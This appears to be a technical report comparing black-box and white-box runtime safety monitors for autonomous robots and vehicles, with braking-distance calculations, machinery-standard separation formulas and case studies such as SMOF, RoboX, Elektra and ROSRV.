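# Black-box and white-box safety monitors for autonomous systems: what each can observe, prevent and infer

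## Safety monitors and the two ways they observe a system

A safety monitor is a component whose only task is to watch an autonomous system while it works and intervene when danger is near. An autonomous system is a robot, vehicle or other system that makes decisions without a human operator. Its controller is the main system that perceives, decides and issues commands. A black-box monitor relies only on its own sensors, while a white-box monitor reads the controller's internal data, the commands it has requested but not yet carried out, or both. The choice between them affects how early the monitor can detect a danger and which faults can defeat it.

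### The controller and its faults

Many times a second, a controller senses its surroundings, decides what to do and issues a command, which the actuators (motors, brakes, steering) carry out. In a delivery robot on a pavement, for example, a laser scanner measures the distance to a pedestrian, the planner chooses to pass on the left, the controller requests a speed and turning rate, and the wheel motors produce them. The part that chooses is the decision mechanism, which may be a conventional planner or a neural network. Before the actuators act on the choice, it exists only as a message inside the machine, called a command request.

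*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes how a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites turns sensor data into velocity commands. The robot's lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser light, produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, which one program flattens into a two-dimensional scan. Another program estimates the robot's motion from the scans, and a third compares them with a stored map to work out where the robot is. The planner combines all this with a goal, finds a path clear of obstacles and publishes a velocity command. The programs exchange results as messages over the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used software layer for robots, and a further program can subscribe to the same messages.

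Any link can fail. Sensor noise, errors in the position estimate or unexpected surroundings can occasionally lead this robot's planner to an unsafe motion. A Knightscope security robot had a simpler failure in July 2016, when it drove into a toddler at a Silicon Valley shopping centre and slightly injured him. The child had fallen over, and the robot did not detect him on the ground.

Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, opens with that accident and argues that nobody can consider a complex system free of faults. Faults are especially hard to rule out in autonomous systems because their software does not always behave the same way twice and their surroundings offer an unlimited number of situations, of which field tests cover only a few. Model checking, which searches every state of a mathematical model of the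 system, can become infeasible as the model grows, and a mistake in the model makes the result unreliable. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* also treats zero faults as hardly attainable and proposes a separate safety channel that observes part of the system and can act on it.

The separate channel helps because it can be small enough to verify. The monitor in *Safe-ROS* enforces a single rule, that the robot must stop when an obstacle is within 5 cm. Benjumea and colleagues wrote it as a short rule-based program, so a model checker could explore all its possible behaviours, which would be infeasible for the planner. For robots that work beside people, Rashid (2026) wrote the monitoring logic of *LeanSafeHRC* in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, so the proofs apply to the same functions that run.

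These proofs cover only the monitor itself. Benjumea and colleagues did not verify the low-level sensor processing or the message system their monitor depends on. A monitor with correct logic can still use stale information or a badly chosen threshold, two of the failures that *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists for monitors.

### Faults, invariants, interventions and permissiveness

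A fault is a defect or disturbance that can make a component behave wrongly. For example, an operator who loads the wrong map introduces a fault, because the robot may then plan a route through a forbidden area.

An observation is a quantity that the monitor can measure or compute, such as the robot's speed. A safety invariant is a condition on observations that must always hold, for instance that the speed *v* stays below a limit *v*max. Masson calls any state that breaks an invariant catastrophic and assumes that the system cannot recover from it. The remaining states are either safe states or warning states, and the system must pass through a warning state to get from a safe state to a catastrophic one. With a speed limit, the warning states are the speeds just under *v*max, and lower speeds are safe.

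The width of the warning band is the safety margin, which is the distance, time or speed kept in reserve so that an intervention still works. Engineers size it for the worst case, using the machine's physics and the time the monitor needs to detect that the system has crossed the threshold and react. If the band is too narrow, the monitor detects the danger correctly but too late for the intervention to work.

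An intervention is what the monitor does in a warning state. Masson distinguishes safety actions, which change the state (braking lowers the speed), from interlocks, which prevent a change. An interlock might keep a robot's arm folded while its wheeled base is moving fast. Cutting the power is the most common intervention, but it is not always safe. Masson cites a study of accidents between people and robots in which most injuries occurred when a robot crushed a person against an object. A robot that shuts down at that point leaves the person pinned.

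Permissiveness is how much useful behaviour the monitor allows the system. A delivery robot with its brakes permanently on would not hit anyone, but it could not make deliveries. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* requires, as a minimum, that a mobile robot always be able to return to a state where it is moving.

Masson states the permissiveness requirement in temporal logic, a notation for claims about what can happen over time. The formula EF *s* means that the system can reach state *s* from its present state, and AG(EF *s*) means that this is true in every state the system can reach. The strong version of permissiveness requires AG(EF *s*) for every non-catastrophic state *s*, so that no intervention permanently prevents part of the robot's normal behaviour. The weak version requires only that EF *s* be true in the starting state. An emergency stop that locks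 the wheels for the rest of the mission can satisfy only the weak version.

A monitor covers only the hazards it can both observe and act on, which may be a minority. Masson studied the hazards of a robot that the company Sterela built to measure the lights along airport runways, with a sensor that passes over the lamps at up to 1.4 m/s. The analysis covered 1,623 possible deviations from the planned mission and yielded ten serious hazards. Masson assigned four to the monitor: excessive speed, losing track of the robot's position (which would make it impossible to clear the runway quickly), entering a prohibited zone, and collision. For nearly all the others, including a flat battery, Masson relied on operating rules for the staff.

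### Where a monitor can observe

A monitor can draw its observations from four places. The table lists them from outside the controller to deep inside it, with the delivery robot as the example.

| Observation point | What the monitor receives | Can it hold back a command request? | Kind of monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own sensors | Distance to a pedestrian, from a scanner that the controller does not use | No | Black-box |
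| Passive listening on internal messages | The controller's own scan, position estimate or planned path | No | White-box |
| Interception of command requests | The requested speed, before the motors receive it | Yes | White-box |
| Inner values of a neural network | Numbers computed inside the network that recognises pedestrians | Not by this alone | White-box |

A monitor is white-box if it uses even one source of information inside the system, even if it also has a full set of sensors. The division depends on what information the monitor receives, not on how forcefully it can act. A black-box monitor may have its own connection to the brakes and be able to stop the robot, even though it has no access to the robot's planned actions.

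Passive listening appeals to engineers because it leaves the controller unchanged. They may not have the source code, and if they do, changing it can upset the timing or invalidate an earlier safety certificate. Masson describes a monitor that avoided these problems by reading the traffic on the communication lines of an autonomous research vehicle. The *Safe-ROS* monitor also listens passively. It is separate software, and Benjumea and colleagues present it as independent oversight, but it subscribes to the same laser scan that the planner uses. That makes it a white-box monitor and exposes it to common-cause failure, since a single lidar fault could make both the controller and the monitor fail.

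Interception puts the monitor on the command path, so that a request takes effect only if the monitor lets it through. A monitor that only listens can at best start braking when the motors are already carrying out a dangerous request. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) distinguishes runtime verification, which observes a program's execution and analyses the record, from runtime enforcement, which also controls whether an operation is released.

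*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) suggests that developers already use internal data a good deal. In this survey, 34 respondents answered a question about how they monitor a running system. The most common method, at 29 percent, was to check that variables stay within their expected ranges. Another 16 percent compared the outcome of each commanded action with its intended result, which requires knowing the command. The sample is small, and because the survey covers monitoring in general, it cannot show how many of these checks would count as safety monitors.

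Few designs rely on the last row of the table. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) proposes a monitoring layer for robots that run on large general-purpose neural networks. The layer reads candidate plans, trajectories and control commands, but not the networks' internal values unless the developer has deliberately exposed them. This restriction is intended to reduce the failures that the monitor and the monitored system share.

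In this report, "black box" and "white box" describe a monitor's access to the system. People also call a neural network a black box because nobody can readily explain its outputs, even when all its internal values are visible. A white-box monitor can still intercept such a network's commands, and a black-box monitor can watch a controller made of ten readable rules. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) use the colours to grade how good the engineers' model of the system is: white if it matches the implementation, grey if it leaves things out on purpose, and black if there is no reliable model.

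Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026), in *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, show why the two senses need separating. They treat a patrolling robot's decision software as a black box but have a mathematical model of the mission's external behavior. Each region of the map has an uncertainty value that falls while the robot observes the region and rises otherwise. Before the mission, they compute for each region a set of values within which its uncertainty can stay. During the mission, the monitor checks that each region's uncertainty is still within its set. They tried this on a real robot in a labyrinth.

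### From the railway safety bag to robots

Robotics took the idea of a separate component that checks a complicated controller from older safety-critical systems. Robotics papers often cite Elektra, an Austrian electronic railway interlocking, which prevents signals and points from being set for conflicting train movements. *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) specified a safety module for Elektra with 100 to 200 safety conditions written as if-then rules. According to *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995), development began in 1985, the first installation went into operation in 1989, and about 15 were running by the time the paper was written. A 1991 article by Peter Klein called the module a "safety bag". The module checked the main channel's commands before they took effect, so it would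 now be called a white-box monitor.

Roboticists adopted the idea under several other names. Mekki-Mokhtar, Blanquart and colleagues listed safety manager, checker and guardian agent among them in *Définition de règles de sécurité-innocuité vérifiables en ligne pour des systèmes autonomes* (2011). LAAS-CNRS surveyed the field in *Independent Safety Systems for Autonomy*, a 2007 report on how designers specify such systems and what the systems can monitor. Some robotic monitors were separate from the controller. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Safety for UGVs* describes a monitor for unmanned ground vehicles that is completely independent of the vehicle's other systems and can slow or stop the vehicle. Masson mentions a tour-guide robot that worked for five months with protections that included a monitor on dedicated hardware.

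After reviewing about twenty designs, Masson concluded that monitors integrated into the control channel have more powerful means of detection and recovery. Independent monitors observe less and can do less, but they can still act as the last barrier when everything else fails, and designers usually keep them simple and build them to a higher standard. Masson's judgement is based on published designs, many of them tried on one robot each, rather than on an experiment comparing the two kinds directly.

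Masson's distinction between integrated and independent monitors also differs slightly from the one between white-box and black-box monitors. An independent monitor in Masson's sense may still filter commands on their way to the actuators, which makes it white-box. One design in the review filters commands and gets all its information about the surroundings from the controller. A designer can decide where to place a monitor separately from what it reads.

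### The delivery robot in numbers

The delivery robot is a made-up example with round numbers. It travels at 1 m/s, a slow walking pace. Its controller can accelerate it at up to 2 m/s², and its brakes slow it at 2 m/s². The monitor and brakes take 0.3 s in total to start slowing the robot after a dangerous condition becomes detectable. The example includes the maximum acceleration because a faulty controller may speed the robot up during those 0.3 s.

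## Monitors that use only their own sensors

A black-box monitor for the delivery robot needs a distance scanner, a wheel-speed sensor, a small computer and a connection to the brakes, all separate from the controller's. The computer repeatedly reads the robot's speed and its distance to the nearest obstacle, then calculates how much room the robot would need to stop. If that is more than the room available, the computer cuts the power to the motors and applies the brakes.

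The 0.3 s in the example has to cover the delay at each step. A scanner that turns 30 times a second delivers a new measurement every 33 ms, so a pedestrian who steps out just after a scan can go undetected for that long. The computer may wait for a second scan to rule out a stray reflection, and the brakes take a moment to grip. The monitor also needs a rule for releasing the brakes. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a hazard analysis of warehouse robots from Amazon Robotics, Negri (2026) counts it as unsafe for a robot to start moving again while a person is still 0.8 m away.

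### The worst-case braking distance

The monitor has no information about what the controller will request next, so it must allow for the worst request the motors can carry out, which is full acceleration towards the pedestrian throughout the reaction time.

Let *v* be the robot's speed, *a* its greatest acceleration, *T* the reaction time and *b* the deceleration that the brakes produce. Before the brakes grip, the robot covers a distance of *vT* + *aT*²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *aT*. A robot that brakes from speed *u* stops after *u*²/(2*b*). Adding the two stretches gives the distance at which the monitor must act:

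*D* = *vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*)

With *v* = 1 m/s, *a* = *b* = 2 m/s² and *T* = 0.3 s, this comes to 0.30 + 0.09 + 0.64 = 1.03 m. The last term is the largest because the robot has reached 1.6 m/s when the brakes take effect. At a steady 1 m/s it would stop in 0.55 m, so a monitor that can hold back a request to accelerate can use a shorter distance than 1.03 m.

The distance shrinks quickly at lower speeds. At 0.5 m/s the robot needs 0.54 m. Even standing still it needs 0.18 m, because a faulty controller could start the motors at full power. A monitor that lowers the permitted speed as people come closer can therefore let the robot work nearer to them than a monitor that can only stop the robot. For warehouse robots that travel at up to 2 m/s, Negri sets a limit of 1 m/s within 2 m of a person and 0.5 m/s within 1 m.

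If the delivery robot's reaction time rises from 0.3 s to 0.4 s, *D* rises from 1.03 m to 1.37 m. Negri describes two ways a warehouse robot's delays can grow without any component failing. In one scenario, a site runs 50 robots on a system designed for 20, and latency rises from 22 to 180 ms. In the other, 15 people and 8 robots crowd the scene, and total latency reaches 116 ms although each component stays within its specification. The analysis requires the stop command to follow within 100 ms of detecting a person in 95 percent of cases, and always within 150 ms.

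An extra 158 ms, the increase in the overloaded warehouse, would lengthen the delivery robot's *D* to 1.59 m. Negri's figures come from scenarios for a design still in development, so they illustrate the problem but do not measure how often it occurs. They also concern the main controller, which runs a large neural network on its camera and lidar data. A black-box monitor with its own computer does not have to wait for that network, and a simple distance check takes about as long in a crowd as in an empty aisle. The monitor can still miss people when something blocks its sensors. In another of Negri's scenarios, a passing robot blocks the lidar's view for 67 ms, or about two scans, and a person walks into the hidden area.

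The monitor must also allow for measurement error. If the scanner can overstate a distance by 5 cm, the monitor must brake when the reading falls to 1.08 m. A speed sensor that reads 0.05 m/s too low also makes the monitor underestimate the stopping distance by about 6 cm.

### Separation distances in the machinery standards

So far the pedestrian has stood still. Factory engineers have long had to allow for people who walk towards a machine, and they use the standard ISO 13855 to decide how far from the danger to place light curtains, scanners and other safeguards. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines the separation distance as the minimum that prevents a person from reaching the hazard before the dangerous machine function has ceased. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the basic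 formula:

*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*DS + *Z*

*K* is the person's approach speed, 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a moving arm. *D*DS is how far a hand or other body part can get past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts. *Z* is the total allowance for the particular installation, including measurement error. *T* here runs until the machine has become safe, so unlike *T* in the braking formula, it usually includes the braking itself.

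DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German accident insurers, works through the formula for a robot arm with a three-dimensional sensor above it. The person walks at 1.6 m/s, the overall response time is 0.3 s and the sensor's position error is 50 mm. If the sensor reliably detects objects 55 mm across, it will detect an upper arm, so the calculation only has to allow for a forearm and hand reaching through, and *S* is 973 mm. If the smallest detectable object is 70 mm across, a whole arm could pass undetected, and *S* rises by nearly half a metre to 1,450 mm.

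For vehicles and other moving machines, DGUV lists further allowances in *Z*, one of them for brakes that weaken with use. The 2024 edition of the standard also added a calculation for mobile machines when nobody knows from which direction a person will come. According to Pilz, this adds a term *S*M for the distance that the hazard itself travels:

*S*M = *v*₀*T* − (*d*/2)*t*m² + (*a*/2)*t*SRP/CS²

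Here *v*₀ is the starting speed, *d* the deceleration, *t*m the time spent braking and *t*SRP/CS the reaction time of the safety controls. The term describes the same motion as *D*, but the version Pilz prints gives too small a value. The delivery robot takes 0.3 s to react and 0.8 s to brake from 1.6 m/s, so *T* is 1.1 s and *S*M is 1.10 − 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.55 m. The missing 0.48 m is *a* × *t*SRP/CS × *t*m, the extra distance the robot covers while braking because it gained speed beforehand. An engineer should work from the full derivation or the standard itself rather than this summary.

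If the robot's own movement accounts for 1.03 m, the separation distance for someone walking straight towards it is 2.84 m. This includes 1.76 m for the person's movement and 0.05 m for measurement error, but no allowance for an outstretched arm. A robot that stopped for everyone within that distance would make slow progress along a busy pavement.

Even this distance rests on assumptions that do not hold on a pavement. ISO limits the standard to people aged 14 and over and excludes running, jumping and falling. The child whom the Knightscope robot hit in 2016 was 16 months old, according to *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016).

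The current standard for industrial robots that share their space with people is ISO 10218-2, published as ISO's *Robotics* (2025). According to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions, it now incorporates a formerly separate document on collaborative robots and covers three kinds of collaboration. In hand-guided control, a person leads the robot. In power and force limiting, contact may happen but must not cause injury. Speed and separation monitoring is most like the delivery robot's monitor, because the machine keeps its distance from people by changing its speed or path as they move.

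### How SMOF derives a monitor's rules

A braking distance sets the threshold for one hazard and one intervention. Many hazards involve several quantities, and the engineer must also decide which intervention to use in each state. LAAS-CNRS built SMOF, the Safety Monitoring Framework, to find rules that are both safe and permissive.

The engineer models one safety invariant at a time and divides each observation into a few ranges. For a speed limit, 0 can stand for speeds below the warning band, 1 for the band itself and 2 for speeds at or above the limit. The model permits every physically possible change. Speed may stay in its range or move to a neighbouring one, but cannot jump from 0 to 2.

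In *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking*, Machin and colleagues make no restrictive assumption about how the controller behaves, so the model includes whatever the worst controller could make the machine do. This makes the method suitable for a black-box monitor. It also makes some modelling mistakes harmless to safety. If the engineer forgets that two quantities depend on each other, the model allows movements that the real system cannot make, but rules that are safe in this larger model are also safe in the real system. However, the permissiveness check is no longer reliable, because the route that keeps a state reachable in the model may not exist in the real system.

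Interventions remove some of the possible changes. Braking, for instance, prevents the speed from rising, but only if the robot has just entered the warning band. Later, its speed may be just below the limit, and the brakes would act too late. A search program tries interventions in the warning states, and NuSMV, a model checker, checks the results against the safety formula AG ¬*cata*, which means that no path leads to a catastrophic state. For the speed limit, the program finds only one solution, which is to brake whenever the speed is in range 1.

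The KUKA robot is a wheeled platform with an arm that carries boxes around a factory. Its collision avoidance relies on distance sensors on the base, so an arm that sticks out beyond the base could hit someone. The invariant therefore forbids the robot from moving at or above a set speed while its arm is extended. Three speed ranges and two arm positions give six states.

| Platform speed | Arm folded | Arm extended |
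| --- | --- | --- |
| Below the warning band | Safe | Safe |
| In the warning band | Warning: lock the arm | Warning: brake |
| At or above the limit | Warning: lock the arm | Catastrophic |

Masson first gave the monitor only the brakes, and SMOF found no set of rules that was both safe and permissive. Braking whenever the speed entered the warning band, regardless of the arm's position, would have been safe. But the platform could then never travel fast, even with its arm folded, and both the strong and the weak version of permissiveness require that state to be reachable. Braking only when the arm was extended would not have been safe, because the robot could accelerate with a folded arm and then extend it.

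A second intervention, locking a folded arm in place, solved the problem, and the program then returned the rules in the table. These rules still restrict the robot. The platform can pass through the warning band with its arm extended, but it cannot stay there, since the brakes slow it down. Machin and colleagues accept this restriction. Masson also considered keeping the brakes as the only intervention and giving up fast travel, which might not have mattered for carrying boxes. A model checker cannot make this choice, because it depends on what the robot is for.

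### When no rule is both safe and permissive

Masson examined six invariants from the Sterela runway robot and the KUKA robot. For four of them, the first attempt gave no satisfying rules, for different reasons.

The Sterela robot must not enter prohibited zones, and its monitor can only bring it to a full stop. Once the robot stops near a zone, it cannot move away, so the rule fails the strong version of permissiveness. Masson accepted the weak version. In practice, someone has to go to the robot, move it to a permitted area and restart it.

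The KUKA robot must not tilt a box too far, because parts could fall out. At first the monitor could not ensure even safety, because it could stop the arm from rotating but could not stop the gripper from picking up a box when it was already tilted. The industrial partner accepted a weaker rule that allowed tilting in the storage area, where parts would fall only a short way. Letting the monitor lock the gripper made the original rule enforceable.

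Collisions were the hardest case. The Sterela robot has to pass its sensor 15 to 20 cm above a runway lamp to measure it, while keeping away from people and vehicles. Its two laser scanners sat low on the platform and could not distinguish a lamp, which fits under the sensor arm, from a person, who does not. A monitor with only those scanners would have had to keep the arm away from everything, including lamps. Masson's solution was to add a third scanner on the arm. If a low scanner detects an object and the high one does not, the object must be low.

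Even with better sensing, a monitor that could only stop the robot would halt it at every lamp. Working with Sterela's engineers over several rounds, Masson added an intervention that prevents the robot from steering any further towards the lamps. The monitor now stops the robot for tall obstacles and restricts its steering for low ones, so it intervenes continuously while the robot measures lights.

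A realistic model with several obstacles had 94 warning states, too many for the search program. The program's fast mode finished in four minutes without finding a solution. Masson wrote the rules by hand, following a simpler model, and a check with NuSMV confirmed that they were safe and met the strong version of permissiveness. A final check found no conflict between the rules for the robot's four invariants.

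Machin and colleagues report a similar difficulty with the KUKA robot, which must keep below a lower speed limit when it carries boxes on its base so that they do not slide off. The monitor could detect a box but could not prevent one from arriving, so to be safe it had to hold the robot to the lower limit even when the base was empty. Under the assumption that only the robot's own arm loads boxes, the program found 32 sets of rules. None of them covers a worker who puts a box on the robot by hand.

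These results come from two robots, and Masson chose to revisit the KUKA invariants because they were instructive, so four failures in six is not a general failure rate. Most of the repairs required a new sensor, a new lock or a new restriction on movement, which are much easier to add while engineers are still designing the robot.

### RoboX among the crowds

SMOF specifies what a monitor should do. The tour-guide robot RoboX provides evidence about separate safety hardware in daily use. Up to eleven of these 115 kg robots guided visitors through a robotics exhibition of about 320 m² at Expo.02, Switzerland's 2002 national exhibition.

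Each robot had one computer for talking to visitors and another for navigation. Tomatis, Terrien and colleagues, in *Designing a Secure and Robust Mobile Interacting Robot for the Long Term*, explain that the robot had to remain harmless even if the navigation computer's electronics or operating system failed. They therefore added a third processor, a simple microcontroller. Jensen, Tomatis and colleagues (2005), in *Robots Meet Humans*, list what it checked:

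- The wheel speed had to stay at or below 0.6 m/s.
- The programs for speed control, obstacle avoidance and the laser scanners had to keep sending watchdog signals, which show that a program is still running.
- When something touched a bumper, the navigation computer had to acknowledge the contact within a short time.

If any check failed, the microcontroller stopped the wheels by short-circuiting the motor windings and set off a light and sound alarm. Only the speed check is purely black-box. The watchdog signals and acknowledgements come from inside the controller, although they carry no information about where the robot is about to go.

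Over 159 days the robots operated for 13,313 hours, drove 3,316 km and served more than 686,000 visitors. Tomatis and colleagues counted 4,086 critical failures, which stopped a robot until someone intervened. The computer for talking to visitors accounted for 3,216, the navigation computer for 694 and hardware for 176. In 504 of the 694 navigation failures the robot had lost track of its position, mainly because visitors or untrained staff had pushed it without disconnecting the motors. A robot ran for an average of 1.41 hours between critical failures during the first three weeks and 4.61 hours afterwards.

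When a controller needs help several times a day, there is good reason to have a safety channel that does not depend on it. But the counts do not measure how many accidents the microcontroller prevented, and the robots' average speed of 0.098 m/s must have kept the danger low anyway.

One failure got past all three checks. In the fifth week, heat in the exhibition hall disabled laser scanners, and the obstacle-avoidance program kept receiving the last scan from before the failure. The robot drove into the next object in its way. A speed limit cannot prevent such a collision, because a robot can hit something at any permitted speed. A monitor with its own distance sensor could have prevented the collision if the sensor had survived the heat. The engineers later extended the safety software on the navigation computer to cover this failure.

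### What the monitor assumes and what it misses

Machin and colleagues assume that the whole safety channel is free of faults and that its sensors have no uncertainty. They leave engineers to approach this ideal through redundancy (duplicate parts) and verification. For the delivery robot, the assumption covers the monitor's scanner, speed sensor, computer, wiring and brakes. A failure in any of these can go unnoticed because the monitor receives no data from the controller and, unless it carries spare sensors, has no other readings to compare with its own.

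In return, the monitor requires no assumptions about the controller. A distance of 1.03 m is enough to stop before reaching a person who is standing still, even if the planner has a software error, an attacker has taken it over, or its neural network has misclassified a pedestrian as a shadow.

That figure depends on the machine and the ground. Machin and colleagues note that braking works as modelled only up to a maximum slope and a maximum motor torque. If wet leaves halve the delivery robot's braking to 1 m/s², *D* grows to 1.67 m, and a monitor that still acts at 1.03 m will act too late. The monitor must also be able to overpower or disconnect the motors, because a faulty controller may keep driving them while the brakes are on.

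The monitor also misses any hazard that its few sensors cannot measure. Sterela's original scanners, for example, could not measure height. Sometimes engineers can change the surroundings to suit the sensors. Masson's hazard analysis recommends putting physical markings around prohibited zones so that the robot can detect them even when its map is wrong. Other quantities are hard to measure. Sterela had planned for its robot to drive itself off the runway if an aircraft needed to land in an emergency, but nobody could measure the battery charge precisely enough to guarantee that the robot would clear the runway. Masson instead proposed tracking the robot's position reliably so that a person could fetch it.

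Better sensors would not close the last gap, because they cannot detect a decision before the robot acts on it. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 1.5 m from the delivery robot, slightly to the left of its path, and the planner decides to turn left and speed up. While that decision is still only a command request, the monitor's scanner measures 1.5 m and its speed sensor reads 1 m/s, just as they would if the planner had decided to stop.

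## Monitors that intercept commands before execution

In the example of the pedestrian 1.5 m ahead, the planner requests a left turn at 1.5 m/s. A monitor on the command path can block that turn before it starts.

### From request to actuator

Suppose the delivery robot's monitor enforces Negri's limit of 1 m/s within 2 m of a person. The motors accept messages only from the monitor, so the planner's requests must go through it. The monitor checks each requested speed and the latest distance to the pedestrian against the limit. A request for 1.5 m/s when the pedestrian is 1.5 m away would break the limit.

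The monitor would have passed a safe request unchanged. It can refuse this one, delay it until the pedestrian is more than 2 m away, or replace it with a safer command, such as continuing straight ahead at 1 m/s.

Blocking a command does not always make a moving robot safe. If the motors keep following the last command they received, the robot will continue at 1 m/s in its old direction. That is acceptable here because the old path passes to one side of the pedestrian. If the pedestrian were standing on that path, the monitor would have to send its own braking command.

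Delaying a command has a different drawback. A left turn that made sense two seconds ago may be wrong by the time the monitor releases it. In *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*, Powell, Arlat and colleagues describe robot software that can reject a badly timed request, queue it, or force the robot into a state where the request is safe. They consider queueing impractical because it can disrupt real-time performance.

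Some rules forbid two activities from overlapping, and the designer has to decide which one takes priority. If the delivery robot must never drive with its parcel hatch open, the monitor can favour the activity already under way by refusing to open the hatch while the robot is driving, or favour the latest request by stopping the robot whenever a request to open the hatch arrives.

The monitor should then report the outcome to the planner. In the robots that Powell and colleagues describe, every request receives a final reply that shows whether the activity finished, stopped early or never started, and a refusal includes its cause. The program that supervises the plan passes failures to the planner, which can repair the plan or make a new one.

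Without that reply, the delivery robot can get stuck. The sensors show that the robot has not turned, so the planner, working from almost the same data, requests the same left turn. The monitor rejects it again, and the cycle can continue until the pedestrian leaves. If the planner also estimates the robot's position from its own past commands, it will place the robot further left than it is. A reply giving the reason, such as "too fast within 2 m of a person", would let the planner request a lower speed or pass on the right.

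### From railway signals to experimental cars

Blocking a command works well on a railway because a red signal is usually a safe default. When a dispatcher requests a route through a station, Elektra's main channel computes which points to move and which signals to clear. The safety bag checks the resulting commands against its rules, one of which might forbid clearing a signal onto an occupied track. If a command fails the check, the signal stays red and the train waits.

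According to Kantz and Koza, Elektra's two channels differ in design, so the same programming mistake is less likely to affect both. The system also runs on triplicated computers so it can keep working when one fails. The approach scaled to large sites. Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002) reports an installation with 188 points in the marshalling yard at Wels. The manufacturer called this installation the largest electronic interlocking in operation in Austria.

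LAAS-CNRS built a comparable check into its robots. Their software has a decisional level, which plans and supervises the mission, and a functional level, whose modules operate the sensors and motors. The Request and Report Checker, or R2C, sits between the two. *An Execution Control System for Autonomous Robots* (2002) introduces a language for specifying when each request is valid and which resources it may use. For example, a request to drive fast might be valid only while the arm is folded. The checker uses the modules' reports to track which activities are running, so it can check each new request against them. Py and Ingrand (2004), in *Dependable execution control for autonomous robots*, explain how to fit this checking into the software of a real-time system.

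The R2C could control which services the modules ran, but not what happened inside a module. Bensalem, Gallien and colleagues therefore replaced it with BIP in *Toward a More Dependable Software Architecture for Autonomous Robots*. BIP is a framework in which engineers model the software's components and their permitted interactions, then generate a controller that enforces the model while the robot runs.

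Developers can also add interception to a robot without changing its programs. *ROSRV*, by Huang, Erdogan and colleagues, describes a tool of the same name that does this for the Robot Operating System. Normally, a program that receives messages looks up the sender's address in a central directory, the ROS Master, and then connects to the sender directly. ROSRV puts its own directory in front of the real one and hides the real one behind a firewall. When the motor program looks up the planner's address, it receives the monitor's address instead. The monitor connects to the planner, and every message between the planner and the motor program passes through the monitor.

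Huang and colleagues tried ROSRV on the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle with a paintball gun that could be aimed at the vehicle itself. Their monitor reads the gun's tilt from the robot's internal messages and drops any trigger command that arrives while the gun is pointing at the vehicle. ROSRV can also modify messages, for instance to reduce an acceleration that might tip the vehicle over. Monitoring added a few milliseconds of delay to messages when more than ten programs were running. The monitored programs receive no sign of the monitor. This makes installation easy, but the program that sent a trigger command isn't notified when the monitor drops it.

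At the Heudiasyc laboratory in Compiègne, France, researchers added a safety bag to experimental autonomous cars. *Risk reduction of experimental autonomous vehicles* starts from a list of ways the car's components can fail, with the severity of each effect, and finds significant risks during experiments. In *Validation of Safety Necessities for a Safety-Bag Component in Experimental Autonomous Vehicles*, Brini, Crubille and colleagues (2018) added a second analysis, of deviations in how people use the vehicle. They used both analyses to derive rules that the safety bag checks against the car's current state. The safety bag can block an action or take one itself. The team validated two of the rules by injecting faults into a robotised Renault Fluence on a test bed that combined the real car with simulation. The test was narrow because it covered only two rules, but fault injection did exercise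 the safety bag in the situations it is meant to handle.

### How a command can escape the check

Interception works only if every command passes through the monitor, the controller cannot alter the monitor, engineers can verify it, and it responds in time. Computer-security engineers have applied the first three requirements to software that guards access to data since the early 1970s. They call a small program that guards access in this way a security kernel.

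*A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) describes a kernel that checks every request to change a light at a road junction. It allows a green light only after all conflicting directions have been red for long enough. The kernel blocks an unsafe output before it reaches the lamps, so drivers may never see the failure. It can also log the output as a software defect.

A short circuit can turn on two conflicting green lights even when every command is safe. Traffic lights therefore also have a separate hardware unit that monitors the lamps and switches the junction to flashing lights when it detects a conflict.

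The hardware unit cannot replace the kernel, because it applies the same minimum delay of 2.6 s at every junction. Ammann gives the example of a direction that needs 4 s of yellow and then 2 s with all conflicting lights red. If a faulty controller waits only 5 s in total, the hardware unit allows the change, but the kernel blocks it because it has the settings for that junction.

A controller that can alter the monitor can remove the check. In ordinary ROS, any program can send a command that shuts down another program, or replace it by starting a new one under the same name. A compromised planner could use either method against a monitor that runs as an ordinary ROS program. ROSRV accepts such commands only from approved machines, which it identifies by their network addresses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not stop an attacker who forges an address or runs a program on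 the same machine as a trusted one. The delivery robot could avoid the problem by running its monitor on a separate processor that the planner cannot reprogram and that has the only connection to the motors.

In *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, Wika and Knight also recommend a kernel small enough to verify. By contrast, according to Ammann, the source code of a full traffic-light controller can exceed 10 megabytes. But a small monitor may depend on a large system beneath it. Huang and colleagues did not formally verify ROSRV, and doing so would require a formal model of ROS itself.

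### Testing the checks on a simulated rover

Powell and colleagues measured how reliably robot software enforces rules about the timing of requests. They tested the functional layer of Dala, a LAAS rover that they set up as a planetary explorer. It had 21 rules in four families:

- A module must be initialised before it carries out any other request.
- Some activities must finish successfully before another can start.
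- Some activities must never run at the same time, and the latest request takes priority.
- Some requests must interrupt a running activity.

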